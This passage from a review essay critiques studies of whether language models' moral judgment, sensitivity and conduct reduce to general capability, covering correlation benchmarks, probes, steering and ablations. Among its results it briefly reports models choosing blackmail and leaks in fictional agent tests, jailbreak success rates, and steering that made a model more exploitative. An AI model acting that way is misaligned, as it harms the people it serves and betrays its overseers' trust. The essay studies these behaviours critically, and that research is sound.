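where the last three terms are the model's average, the language's average and the overall average. The correlations shrank to 0.23 and −0.03. Choi and colleagues take this to suggest that general language ability alone doesn't explain the differences in safety.

The adjusted result suggests that if Grok does unusually well on MMLU in Korean, compared with its own average and with other models' Korean scores, it will be only slightly more sensitive in Korean by the same comparisons. But the reduction claim is mostly about why some models do better than others overall, and subtracting each model's average removes those differences. The original 0.84 is therefore still evidence for the claim, though it comes from only ten models.

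### Scores for moral reasoning

Some evidence suggests that moral reasoning is less tied to general capability than performance on ETHICS was. *MoReBench* (2025) scores models' reasoning about ethical scenarios against rubrics written by people, and finds that neither LMArena ratings nor benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general reasoning strongly predict those scores. The models did best at avoiding harmful outcomes (85.1% on average) and worst at the logical process of moral reasoning (64.9%). The weakness in logical process is surprising in models built to reason, but those criteria may have been harder to satisfy.

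Low scores may also reflect the prompt more than the model. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that even some smaller models do well on four abilities involved in moral reasoning when researchers elicit those abilities better. If so, size limits these abilities less than the usual scores suggest, and differences between models may partly reflect how well the standard prompt suits each one.

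*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) used regression to predict the average Kohlberg stage of 13 models' moral explanations, a measure of how advanced the reasoning sounds. The eight predictors together explained 84% of the variance, which sounds like strong support for reduction. But eight useless predictors would explain 8/12, or 67%, of the variance among 13 models on average. The usual correction for this gives

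$$1 - (1 - 0.84)\times\frac{13-1}{13-8-1} = 0.52$$

and the regression as a whole wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.183). The paper concludes that conventional measures of language capability don't map onto Kohlberg stage. This isn't justified either, because the predictors described the responses themselves, such as their length and number of sentences, and a long answer isn't a sign of a capable model. A better study would regress several moral tasks on a broad capability score in a much larger sample, then look at how the leftover scores correlate.

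### How the choice of models changes the answer

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) shows how a small sample can mislead. It compared 160 benchmarks with people's ratings of four Llama 2 chat models, which differed mainly in size. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most ratings, but ratings for safety and for resisting dishonest or harmful prompts correlated negatively with most benchmarks. The paper describes a dominant "general ability" factor and two further dimensions. But once averages are subtracted, the scores of four models can vary in at most three dimensions, whatever the tests measure. Any two scores that rise steadily with model size will also correlate almost perfectly, even if they measure different abilities.

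The range of capability in the sample matters too. If a moral test and capability correlate at $r$ among all models, and a researcher samples models whose capability has only a fraction $u$ of the full standard deviation, the expected correlation is

$$\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.80 falls to 0.32 if $u$ is a quarter. This could explain much of the result in *MoReBench*, which compared only leading reasoning models. A wide range of models could also inflate a correlation. The models that Ren and colleagues studied ranged from one with half a billion parameters, which may barely follow an ETHICS scenario, to Mixtral 8x22B. Their correlation of 0.82 may mainly reflect the gap between models that can understand the scenarios and models that can't. It may be much weaker evidence about whether capability predicts moral performance among models that understand them.

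The correlation between jailbreak resistance and cultural sensitivity also changes with the set of models. Across the ten leading models in *XL-SafetyBench*, jailbreak success and cultural sensitivity correlated at −0.74, which might suggest a common moral or safety factor. Among the seven whose developers keep their weights private, the correlation was −0.27. With so few models, the true value could lie anywhere between about −0.85 and 0.6, so this weaker correlation doesn't show that the two abilities are separate in those seven.

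Scores near the top or bottom of a scale cause further problems. When Wang and colleagues used a single jailbreak prompt, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test couldn't distinguish between those 11. A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. In *XL-SafetyBench*, only 8.0% of the jailbreaks succeeded against CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, but 62.9% of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent. AgentHarm likewise counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Weak models therefore score better than they should on some propensity tests, which could help explain why capability sometimes correlates negatively with safety.

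Finally, models share training data. If newer models have seen more of the published moral and non-moral benchmarks, their scores on all of them will rise together, which will look like general capability. Similarities between related models also reduce the effective sample size, as they do with questionnaires.

### Does judging track capability while propensity does not?

The table collects the main correlations with capability, with the signs arranged so that a positive number means that more capable models did better.

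| Test | Kind of measure | Correlation with capability | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday moral scenarios (ETHICS) | Judging | 0.82 | 26 |
| Agent records, balanced accuracy | Judging | 0.71 | 20 |
| Agent records, specificity | Judging | 0.16 | 20 |
| Hidden cultural problems | Noticing | 0.84 | 10, in ten languages |
| Avoiding harm in text games | Propensity | −0.50 | 26 |
| Resisting sycophancy | Propensity | −0.67 | 26 |
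| Avoiding a forbidden tool under pressure | Propensity | 0.10 | 12 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Propensity | −0.44, later −0.16 | 21, later 40 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Propensity | 0.08, later 0.34 | 21, later 41 |

The studies measured capability in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. The evidence mostly supports the first half of the reading, since tests of telling right from wrong mostly track capability. The exception is specificity, which can be high simply because a model rarely accuses anyone. The second half needs rewording because propensities do sometimes correlate with capability, but the direction depends on the behavior and on which models are in the sample. The blackmail correlation that Wang and colleagues found in fictional scenarios weakened when they added more models, though their data can't rule out that the true correlation is still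 −0.44.

This is hard to reconcile with the full reduction claim, which predicts that more capable models will do better on every valid moral test. The developer seems to matter more. After adjusting for MMLU and a test of graduate-level science, Wang and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for about a third of the variation in models' rankings on blackmail and leaks, and more than half on jailbreaks. This doesn't prove that post-training is responsible, because each developer contributed only a few models and the two capability tests may miss skills that agents need. But it is what we would expect if models got most of their knowledge from pretraining and most of their conduct from post-training.

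Some tests also remained correlated after controlling for capability. Among 19 models, AgentHarm scores had a partial correlation of 0.72 with jailbreak resistance, averaged over three jailbreak prompts (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). This is far above the 0.09 in the worked example. But AgentHarm's partial correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13, which gives little support to a single moral factor, although the sample was too small to establish that the two correlations differ. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both use harmful requests of the kind that developers train models to refuse, whereas no one asks the model to commit blackmail. The 0.72 correlation may therefore reflect refusal training rather than any of Rest's components. Correlations across models can't show whether refusing and judging are separate inside a single model, but experiments that change one and check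 the other could.

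## Do language models represent different moral considerations separately?

Researchers have to examine what a single model computes as it processes text to find out how it is organized. The studies in this section test whether a model represents care differently from loyalty, or rules differently from outcomes, so they are more relevant to Moral Foundations Theory and the dual-process theory than to Rest's components.

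### Probes and cosines

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. OLMo-2 1B, a small model from the research institute Ai2, has 16 layers and computes 2,048 activations per token at each layer. You can think of each list as a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. Averaging the points for all the tokens in a sentence gives a point, $h$, for the sentence.

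A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on such points. To make one for care, they collect some sentences about people getting hurt and some with no moral content, then look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

$$w \cdot h + b$$

positive for the moral sentences and negative for the others. The weights give the probe direction. If a sentence's point moves that way, the probe becomes more confident that the sentence is about care. A probe for loyalty has its own direction, and the cosine of the angle between the two measures how similar they are:

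$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\|w_1\|\,\|w_2\|}$$

If the cosine between the two probes' directions is 1, the probes respond to exactly the same thing. If it is 0, the directions are perpendicular, so moving a point along one doesn't change the other probe's score. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine about 0.02 away from zero.

A probe with this many weights can perfectly separate a few dozen sentences even if their labels are random, so only its accuracy on new sentences is informative.

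### Six moral foundations in the OLMo models

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, distinguishes three patterns that the moral foundations might form inside a model:

- **Collapse:** the directions for all the foundations are nearly the same, with cosines close to 1. The model registers that a text is moral, but not which kind of moral concern it raises.
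- **Isolation:** the directions are perpendicular, with cosines close to 0. The model has a category for each foundation, and the categories have nothing in common.
- **Integration:** the directions differ but overlap, and the overlaps follow relationships known from moral psychology.

Collapse would be consistent with models having a single moral factor, and integration with models dividing moral content as people do.

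The study used 40 pairs of sentences for each of six moral foundations, 32 for training and eight for testing. Each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, grammar and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the pairs from handwritten examples, and automatic checks removed the poor ones. The study tested three models that had not gone through post-training: OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B, and a model of the same family that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

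In OLMo-2 1B, every probe classified all its test sentences correctly in at least one layer. With only 16 test sentences per foundation, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 79%. The test also compared each foundation only with neutral sentences, so a high score doesn't show that a probe can distinguish care from loyalty.

The cosines between the moral directions are more informative. At layer 7 they averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.19 between care and authority to 0.33 between loyalty and authority, and the averages in the other two models were similar. The directions have clearly not collapsed into one. To test whether they were isolated from each other, Reblitz-Richardson repeated the procedure with six non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and grammatical correctness, and got an average of 0.013. The moral directions therefore share something that the non-moral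 ones don't.

A little arithmetic shows how much they share. If $k$ directions of length 1 all have the same cosine $c$ with each other, the fraction of their total squared length that lies along one shared axis is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k} = \frac{1 + 5 \times 0.26}{6} = 0.38$$

The shared axis accounts for 38%, compared with 17% (1/6) if the six directions were perpendicular. The other five dimensions account for about 12% each, roughly a third as much as the shared axis. The 38% follows directly from the cosine, so it isn't additional evidence for integration.

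Only the low cosines rule out collapse. The study also cites its finding that the directions span five "effective dimensions" at every layer, but that calculation first subtracts the average of the six directions, which removes whatever they have in common. Six directions whose pairwise cosines were all 0.99 would also score five, as would six random ones.

### What the shared axis might be

The comparison with non-moral concepts is weaker than it looks, because the six foundations are all moral concerns, whereas tense and topic are unrelated to each other. Probes for six sports, such as football and tennis, would presumably have overlapping directions too, because all the sentences would be about sport. The gap between 0.26 and 0.013 shows that moral concerns have more in common than unrelated concepts do, which most people would have guessed.

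The shared axis may not be moral. Sentences about betrayal and cruelty are also upsetting, so the six directions could overlap because they all respond to emotionally charged text. Sentiment was one of the six non-moral concepts, but one concept can't show how much the directions for several kinds of emotional text would overlap. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and names the missing control, a set of non-moral emotional sentences with matched neutral ones.

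Cosines also depend on what the researcher uses as neutral text. Let $a$ and $b$ be the average activations for two concepts and $n$ the average for one set of neutral sentences that serves for both. A common shortcut is to take $a-n$ and $b-n$ as the two directions. If $a$, $b$ and $n$ are perpendicular and equally long, then

$$\cos(a-n,\ b-n) = \frac{\|n\|^2}{\|a-n\|\,\|b-n\|} = \frac{1}{2}$$

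Directions for two unrelated concepts look similar when both are computed against the same neutral sentences, because both point away from those sentences. The study confirmed this with six non-moral concepts, whose average cosine rose from 0.013 to 0.53 when they shared one neutral set. The main moral result avoids this problem because each moral sentence has its own neutral partner.

The replication has the same problem. It used 30 of the human-written Moral Foundations Vignettes with a shared neutral baseline, so its cosines of 0.42 to 0.62 are weak evidence about morality. A more useful result is that the direction for a given foundation in the vignettes had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the direction for the same foundation in the original sentences, which is no higher than the typical cosine between two different foundations in the main results. Directions computed from only five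 vignettes per foundation are noisy, which would lower these cosines. Still, the low values are hard to reconcile with the idea that the probes had found a general direction for care.

### Do the foundations form the same groups as in people?

Moral Foundations Theory groups care, fairness and liberty as individualizing foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as binding foundations, which hold communities together. If models shared this structure, cosines should be higher within the groups than between them. At layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, they averaged 0.265 within the groups and 0.260 between them.

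Reblitz-Richardson tested the difference by comparing this split with every other way of dividing six foundations into two groups of three. Only ten such divisions exist, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.10, and no result could have been significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 across layers. The test was too weak to rule out a small effect, but a difference of 0.005 gives no reason to suspect one.

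The study's definition of integration requires overlaps to follow known psychological relationships, and these don't. The study instead emphasizes that its clustering method paired care with sanctity at ten of the 16 layers, and suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. But care and sanctity are less similar than the average pair at all three layers for which the study reports cosines. The method may pair them mainly because neither is close to anything else.

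*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* examined the question in 14 larger models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, half of them post-trained. For each foundation, the study took the average activation for vignettes about that foundation and subtracted the average for other vignettes, about either another foundation or breaches of social convention. It then measured how far Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation lay along each resulting direction.

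They didn't find the individualizing and binding groups either. Loyalty and authority were almost indistinguishable in all 14 models. In 12 models, sanctity was separate from the rest, and fairness was closer to authority than to care. The OLMo results agree on two points. Loyalty and authority had the highest cosine at layer 7, and fairness was slightly closer to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26). The studies used different models, texts and methods, so their agreement is some evidence for these two findings.

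Merging loyalty with authority mildly supports the hypothesis that models have moral parts of their own. The researchers point out that the individualizing and binding groups don't appear consistently across human cultures, so a model that merges the two may differ more from the theory than from people. The merger could also come from the texts. If posts about loyalty and posts about authority often discuss politics, even a model with separate concepts of each would have difficulty distinguishing them.

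The Reddit posts also give a better idea of how distinct these directions are. The separation is modest, although the paper describes the foundations as "highly separable". In the median model without post-training, a randomly chosen post labeled as being about authority lies further along the authority direction than a randomly chosen non-moral post 61% of the time. The equivalent figure for loyalty is 56%, and guessing would give 50%. Both figures come from the layer that separated the posts best. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model before post-training, the moral posts scored lower than the non-moral ones at a third of the layers, averaged over the five foundations. After post-training, this fell to 4% of the layers.

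The OLMo probes, by contrast, were nearly perfect on their test sentences. The texts may explain part of the gap, because the OLMo test sentences came from the same writer as the training sentences, while the Reddit posts came from thousands of people who weren't trying to illustrate a theory. Other differences between the studies could also contribute.

### Pushing a model along a moral direction

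A direction that separates two kinds of text might have no effect on the model's output. *Tracing Moral Foundations* tested this by steering the models, adding a foundation's direction to their activations while they answered a newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The added vector was at most 20% as long as a typical activation at that layer. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding more of the direction steadily raised the score for the matching foundation, and subtracting it lowered the score. In the 11 models also tested for general knowledge, MMLU scores fell by no more than 2.25 percentage points.

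This is better evidence than a probe can provide, because the researchers changed the representation and observed the effect. But the 68 out of 70 is weaker evidence than it seems, because for each combination they chose the layer with the steepest reliable rise. A small push in almost any direction will change a model's answers roughly in proportion to the size of the push, raising the score at some layers and lowering it at others. With dozens of layers to choose from, even a random direction might often succeed. The slopes also cover only the matching score, so they show that the care direction raises care scores, but not that it leaves loyalty scores unchanged. A direction that made a model give higher ratings in general would pass the same test.

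A second experiment largely avoids that problem. The researchers steered the models along the difference between care and authority and gave them a questionnaire from a different theory, which measures basic human values. Steering toward care should raise scores for concern about others' welfare and lower scores for tradition and conformity, so a tendency to give higher ratings can't produce the whole pattern. The scores changed in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases (76%), compared with 50% expected by chance. The cases aren't independent, because some scores are averages of others and many of the models are related. Results varied greatly between models. Four models matched every prediction, including one about political views, while Mistral 7B without post-training matched none.

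So in some models these directions influence the model's answers about its values. This doesn't show that they influence how it would treat a patient or a colleague, because questionnaire scores predicted behavior poorly in the tests by Jung and colleagues. Reblitz-Richardson also steered and removed the OLMo directions and found effects on text about the matching foundation, but describes these checks as preliminary because they had no comparison with random directions.

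### Rules and consequences

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) tested whether models represent a question about rules differently from a question about outcomes, and whether this difference is separate from the verdict. Shi took scenarios from existing benchmarks, including ETHICS, and paired each with two questions. The rule-framed question stated a norm and asked whether the action was acceptable under it. The outcome-framed question was "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved, is this action acceptable?" Under each framing, half the actions were acceptable according to the benchmark and half weren't, which gave four groups of 180 training examples.

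Shi trained one probe to detect the framing and another to detect the correct verdict in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In Qwen, positions along the framing direction correlated at 0.90 with the framing and at 0.03 with the verdict. Positions along the verdict direction correlated at 0.86 with the verdict and at 0.02 with the framing. The two sets of positions correlated with each other at 0.03, and the correlation was similarly small in the other models.

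Shi calls the directions orthogonal and the pattern a double dissociation. But the near-zero figures are correlations between positions, not the cosine between the directions, and the design almost guaranteed them. Framing and verdict were uncorrelated in the training examples, so two probes that tracked them well had little room to correlate with each other. In Qwen the correlation couldn't have exceeded

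$$0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.03 \times 0.86 + \sqrt{(1-0.90^2-0.03^2)(1-0.86^2-0.02^2)} \approx 0.27$$

Everything other than framing and verdict could add at most the square root. A double dissociation would also require impairing each ability while sparing the other. Shi removed the two directions from Qwen's activations and found almost no selective effect.

It's also unclear what the probes detected. On held-out benchmark questions, the verdict probe was right every time, but Qwen's own answers were right only 61.3% of the time. Either Qwen's activations contained the correct answers and its output didn't reflect them, or the probe picked up some cue in how the benchmark items were built.

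The second explanation is likely for the framing probe. Shi wrote 32 new questions without the standard templates and compared the probe with simpler classifiers that used only the words. The table gives the proportion of questions whose framing each one identified.

| Classifier | Benchmark wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 1.000 | 0.594 |
| Learned from single words | 1.000 | 0.500 |
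| Learned from word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 |
| Handmade keyword detector | 0.879 | 0.750 |

The probe's score of 0.594 means it got 19 out of 32 right, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in five. The keyword detector got 24 right. In another test, Shi trained the probe on three sources of scenarios and tested it on the fourth, holding out each source in turn. The probe scored 0.90 or better on three of the sources but 0.517 on the other, where both kinds of question begin with "Given that", so the standard opening no longer reveals the answer.

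Steering along the framing direction changed Qwen's answers about 2.3 times as much as steering along random directions. Shi also tried it on ten scenarios for which the two framings have opposite correct answers. In one, a doctor with a single dose of a drug must choose between a child and a 70-year-old who was on the waiting list first. Steering raised the number of correct answers to the rule-framed questions from four to seven and changed no answers to the outcome-framed ones. Shi argues that a general push toward "acceptable" would have changed answers under both framings. That doesn't follow, because a push changes an answer only if the model was close to giving the other one, and Shi grants that Qwen may have been too confident about the outcome-framed questions for steering to change them. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. For acceptable actions with a rule-framed question,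 the paper reports a shift of +2.03 toward "acceptable" in its main results but −1.08 in its comparison of layers, apparently under the same conditions.

Shi concludes that the models are sensitive to moral framing, but doesn't claim that they have internalized two ways of reasoning. That caution is right, because on neutral questions a model's position along the framing direction had no detectable relation to whether it reasoned from rules or from outcomes (r = −0.056).

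### Why readable content isn't a separate process

A language model has to represent what a text is about to predict the next word. It therefore represents hospitals and courtrooms differently, and a probe can learn to tell them apart, but this doesn't show that the model has a separate faculty for each. Similarly, a probe that distinguishes care from loyalty doesn't show that the model evaluates them separately, because a single process could evaluate both.

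Several results suggest that the probes mostly detect subject matter or style. In OLMo-2 1B, the probes were already 94% to 100% accurate at the first layer, where the model has done little more than look up the words. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the larger OLMo model's activations for moral sentences by similarity, without using the labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations. Probes could find information about the foundations, but the activations differed mainly in other ways.

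The same study also trained probes on short stories that set two moral foundations against each other, such as one about a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. On average, only 12% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4% for foundations it didn't involve. The study attributes most of the remainder to a representation of moral conflict itself. But the dilemmas were stories and the single-foundation sentences were plain statements, so some of the remainder probably reflects that difference in style.

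*Tracing Moral Foundations* examined its moral directions using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few simpler features out of many thousands. GPT-5.1 described the web text that activated the features closest to each direction, and human reviewers checked the descriptions. In the post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model, several care features respond to descriptions of atrocities and mass suffering, which fits the care label. However, one authority feature responds to mentions of assistants, including assistant professors, and another to organizational management. A sanctity feature responds to discussion of health and immunity. These topics tend to accompany moral concerns, but a model could detect all of them without evaluating anything.

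Artificial test material makes this confusion more likely. When a language model writes 40 sentences about sanctity, it may produce textbook examples with similar vocabulary, and a probe can learn the vocabulary. *Tracing Moral Foundations* used gpt-5-mini to expand the human-written vignettes to roughly 200 per category. Its instructions for vignettes about emotional harm excluded authority figures and conflicts between groups. This helps psychologists keep the concepts separate, but it also means that a direction could distinguish care from authority just by whether a boss or a teacher appears. When 39 people rated a sample, they judged the acts in the new vignettes about as wrong as those in the originals (3.31 against 3.45 out of 5). These ratings suggest that the acts are similarly serious, but they don't test whether each foundation has its own telltale words. Templates like Shi's are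 more vulnerable to this problem because they use the same telltale words every time.

A better experiment would keep the setting constant and vary one consideration at a time. A researcher could write many versions of the false blood pressure entry in which the patient is or isn't in danger, the colleague is a close friend or a stranger, and the hospital does or doesn't require a report. Different people would write the versions so that an author's habits didn't reveal which considerations were present. A care direction learned from these cases should also work on cases about a false safety record in a factory. If removing that direction changed only the verdicts that depended on someone being in danger, that would be good evidence that the model treats care as a separate consideration.

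## Can one moral component in a model be changed without the others?

If moral sensitivity, judgment and motivation are separate in a language model, researchers should be able to damage one and leave the others working. They can check this by running the same tests before and after steering the model or ablating part of it (usually by setting some of its weights or activations to zero).

### Lesions in models and in people

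These experiments resemble the studies of patients with VMPC damage, except that the researcher controls the damage. Koenigs and colleagues had to compare their six patients with other people, but a researcher can test the same model before and after damaging it, then undo the damage. No two strokes destroy exactly the same tissue, but a researcher can make the same lesion in many copies of a model, or make it a little larger each time.

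Models also allow a better control. Almost any damage lowers some scores, so a researcher needs to know what an arbitrary lesion of the same size would do. In a model, the researcher can remove randomly chosen parts many times and see how far the scores usually fall. If removing a supposed care feature lowers the score on a test of care by ten points, and removing a random feature lowers it by nine, the care feature is not very special. The 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain were a rough version of this control, but researchers cannot give people matched injuries at random.

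Model lesions have their own weaknesses. Zeroing part of a model can put it in a state that never occurred during training. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) compares the errors of lesioned models with those of people with aphasia, a loss of language ability after brain damage. It treats a lesion as a stress test, which may not reveal what the missing part normally does. Researchers can also search thousands of features for one that produces the expected pattern when lesioned, whereas nobody chooses where a stroke does its damage.

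### Exploitation, empathy and deception

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) used steering to test whether bad character in a model has separate parts. They started from the Dark Triad, three antisocial traits that psychologists often study together: Machiavellianism (cold, strategic manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy. People with these traits tend to understand what others feel without sharing it.

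Berg and Lulla had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct respond to 140 questionnaire items twice, once in the role of a manipulative person and once in the role of a kind one. They looked for the sparse autoencoder features that differed most between the two sets of responses and picked three, labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". They then amplified all three while the model took a set of tests without playing a role. The table gives the model's average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

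| Measure | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Antisocial choices in 12 everyday scenarios | 1.38 | 2.15 |
| The two scenarios about deception | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 |
| Enjoyment of others' suffering | 1.25 | 2.33 |
| Caring about others | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Understanding others' feelings (cognitive empathy) | 3.92 | 3.50 |

The steered model became much more willing to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage (from 2 to 4) and to retaliate for a public insult (from 2 to 3.4). It was still as unwilling to let a colleague take the blame or to hide a car's defect from a buyer. Its answers also stayed the same in a game where it could mislead another player about which option paid more. Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception may depend on different mechanisms, and suggest that safety training has protected models against deception in particular.

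The paper reports an effect size of 10.62 for the 12 scenarios, while psychologists usually call 0.8 large. An effect size is the change in the average score divided by the spread of the scores. Here it is so high because the spread comes from five runs of the same model on the same questions, and those runs barely differed. The change itself is 0.77 points on a five-point scale. The effect size shows that this change is repeatable, but further runs wouldn't establish whether it also occurs in other scenarios.

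The deception result is weaker. Both items already had the lowest possible score, so steering could not lower them. Their scores could rise, since a prompt telling the model that it was "deeply Machiavellian" raised the average of the 12 scenarios to 4.83, which is possible only if each deception item reached at least 3. Still, steering that moves one answer from 2 to 4 may be too weak to move an answer that is harder to change. The game is even less informative. The Machiavellian prompt didn't change the model's answers there either, so the game probably can't detect deceptiveness in this model.

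Some of the answers that did change also involve deception. The steered model became more willing to let a useful misunderstanding continue (from 2 to 3.6), an item the study counts as exploitation. In one moral dilemma, it also began to endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. So the claim that answers about deception didn't change depends partly on which items count as deception.

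The result for cognitive empathy has a different problem, which is that it comes from a self-report questionnaire, so the model could score well without understanding other people's feelings. The drop also wasn't clearly smaller than the others. Cognitive empathy fell 46% of the way to the midpoint of the scale, and caring fell 50%. We would expect similar drops if steering had simply pushed every answer toward the middle, but callousness went well past the midpoint, so that can't be the whole explanation.

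The profile could also come from a familiar character in fiction and psychology books, the manipulator who understands people well but doesn't care about them. Berg and Lulla found their features by having the model play such a person, and the Machiavellian prompt alone produced high cognitive empathy (4.27), low caring (1.83) and maximum callousness. Steering may therefore have strengthened a single persona that combines these traits as some humans do, because the training text describes such people that way. In that case, steering would have changed the model's character as a whole rather than damaged a separate empathy component.

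### What the dilemmas add

The model also rated harmful actions in 20 moral dilemmas, ten congruent and ten incongruent, and Berg and Lulla counted a rating of 4 or 5 as accepting the harm. This makes it possible to apply the process dissociation equations, in which $U$ estimates concern for outcomes and $D$ aversion to harm. The unsteered model accepted harm in 20% of both kinds, so it rejected 80% of each:

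$$U = 0.80 - 0.80 = 0 \qquad D = \frac{0.80}{1-0} = 0.80$$

After steering, it accepted harm in 48% of congruent and 50% of incongruent dilemmas:

$$U = 0.52 - 0.50 = 0.02 \qquad D = \frac{0.50}{1-0.02} = 0.51$$

$U$ was zero before steering, so it had no room to fall. The result therefore doesn't establish that steering weakened the model's aversion to harm but spared its concern for outcomes, as if the model had acquired the psychopathic traits in Conway's study. The same calculation for the study's other conditions gives further reasons to doubt this interpretation.

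| Condition | Harm accepted (congruent, incongruent) | $U$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20%, 20% | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Three dark features, half strength | 18%, 40% | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Three dark features, full strength | 48%, 50% | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Three dark features, subtracted | 40%, 36% | −0.04 | 0.62 |
| Three features found by keyword | 46%, 56% | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Machiavellian prompt | 40%, 50% | 0.10 | 0.56 |

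Adding and subtracting the dark features both lowered $D$, although subtracting them should have made the model kinder. Features that Berg and Lulla had found by searching for words such as "narcissistic" lowered $D$ just as much, but left the scores on the 12 scenarios unchanged. The simplest explanation is that many kinds of interference make this model accept more harm in dilemmas. Testing randomly chosen features would have checked this, but the study didn't include them. One value of $U$ is also negative, which is impossible for a probability.

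The dilemma results also depend on a small sample and on the choice of cutoff. The rise from 20% to 50% comes from three dilemmas out of ten. Every accepted harm in the steered condition was rated exactly 4, so with a cutoff of 5 the steered model would have accepted none.

Berg and Lulla also amplified each feature separately. The manipulation feature made the model more exploitative without making it more aggressive or callous, while the "without consequences" feature increased both aggression and callousness. This is the study's best evidence for separate parts. It isn't a double dissociation, because the "without consequences" feature had the broadest effects of the three, and Berg and Lulla don't report that it left exploitation unchanged. They also say that the features together had a larger effect on the scenarios than the sum of their separate effects, but by their own figures the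 separate increases (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32) add up to 0.85, more than the combined increase of 0.77.

### Moral judgment and refusal

Post-training teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Models can also say which actions are wrong, so a model might refuse a request because it judges the request to be wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests whether refusal can be separated from moral judgment.

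In OLMo-3 7B, an intervention that reduced the model's refusal rate from 25% to zero left the accuracy of its moral judgments almost the same (0.73 against 0.75). However, OLMo-3 rarely refused before the intervention, so there was little refusal to remove. The result is also only a single dissociation, since no intervention damaged judgment and spared refusal.

Llama 3.1 8B gave a different result. It initially refused nine out of ten harmful requests. When a similar intervention suppressed these refusals, the accuracy of its moral judgments fell from 0.75 to 0.604. Random ablations left accuracy at about 0.747, with a spread of 0.007, so general damage alone doesn't explain the fall. Stronger interventions also caused larger falls.

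A second experiment used pairs of similar requests that the model judged differently. Reblitz-Richardson copied moral information from the model's processing of one request into its processing of the other, then measured how much its leaning toward refusal and its moral verdict shifted. In OLMo-3, copying this information produced 66% of the full effect on the verdict but only 24% of the full effect on refusal. In Llama, the figures were 79% and 85%. OLMo-3 seems to refuse mainly in response to a narrow signal of harm and to use much more information when it judges, whereas Llama seems to use the broader information for both. The difference between OLMo-3's two figures needs a larger test, because it rests on 42 pairs and the paper's confidence interval for it includes zero.

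If these results hold up, whether judgment and refusal are separate depends on the language model. Two models with similar moral judgment can connect it to refusal in different ways, presumably because their developers trained them differently. We also shouldn't equate refusal with what Rest called motivation, even though a model that still judges correctly after it stops refusing resembles a person who knows what is right and doesn't do it. Refusal is a response to a harmful request, and in the case of the false blood pressure entry, nobody asks the nurse for anything.

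### Theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning

Moral judgment also relies on theory of mind. For example, judging Grace's action requires recognizing that she thought the powder was sugar. If a model has separate components for theory of mind, removing them should change some of its moral judgments but not others.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested whether models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind as for pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. For example, someone who says "It's cold in here" may be asking you to close the window. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. General capability could explain that correlation, so they also ran ablations on 20 of the models.

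The researchers borrowed a method neuroscientists use to find brain regions. One set of stories required reasoning about someone's mind, such as where a man will look for keys that another person has moved. A control set had a similar structure but involved no one's mind, such as what an outdated printed bus schedule shows. The researchers found the units (single numbers in the output of a layer) that responded most differently to the two sets. They zeroed up to 1% of a model's units and compared the result with zeroing the same number of units that responded almost equally to both sets.

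Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than removing the control units did. Scores on two tests of basic language didn't fall detectably. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that theory of mind and pragmatics share mechanisms.

The evidence that these units are specific to reasoning about minds is limited. On the scale of the paper's statistical model, theory-of-mind performance fell by 0.25, only 0.06 more than after the control ablation. If the two estimates are directly comparable, ablating the control units did about three quarters as much damage as ablating the supposed theory-of-mind units. The researchers also predicted that the ablation would hurt pragmatics more than basic language, but the data didn't clearly support this (0.17, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.41). The ablation also affected entity tracking,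 which means keeping track of which objects are where, about as much as it affected theory of mind. The units may therefore help the model follow a story and have no special role in reasoning about minds.

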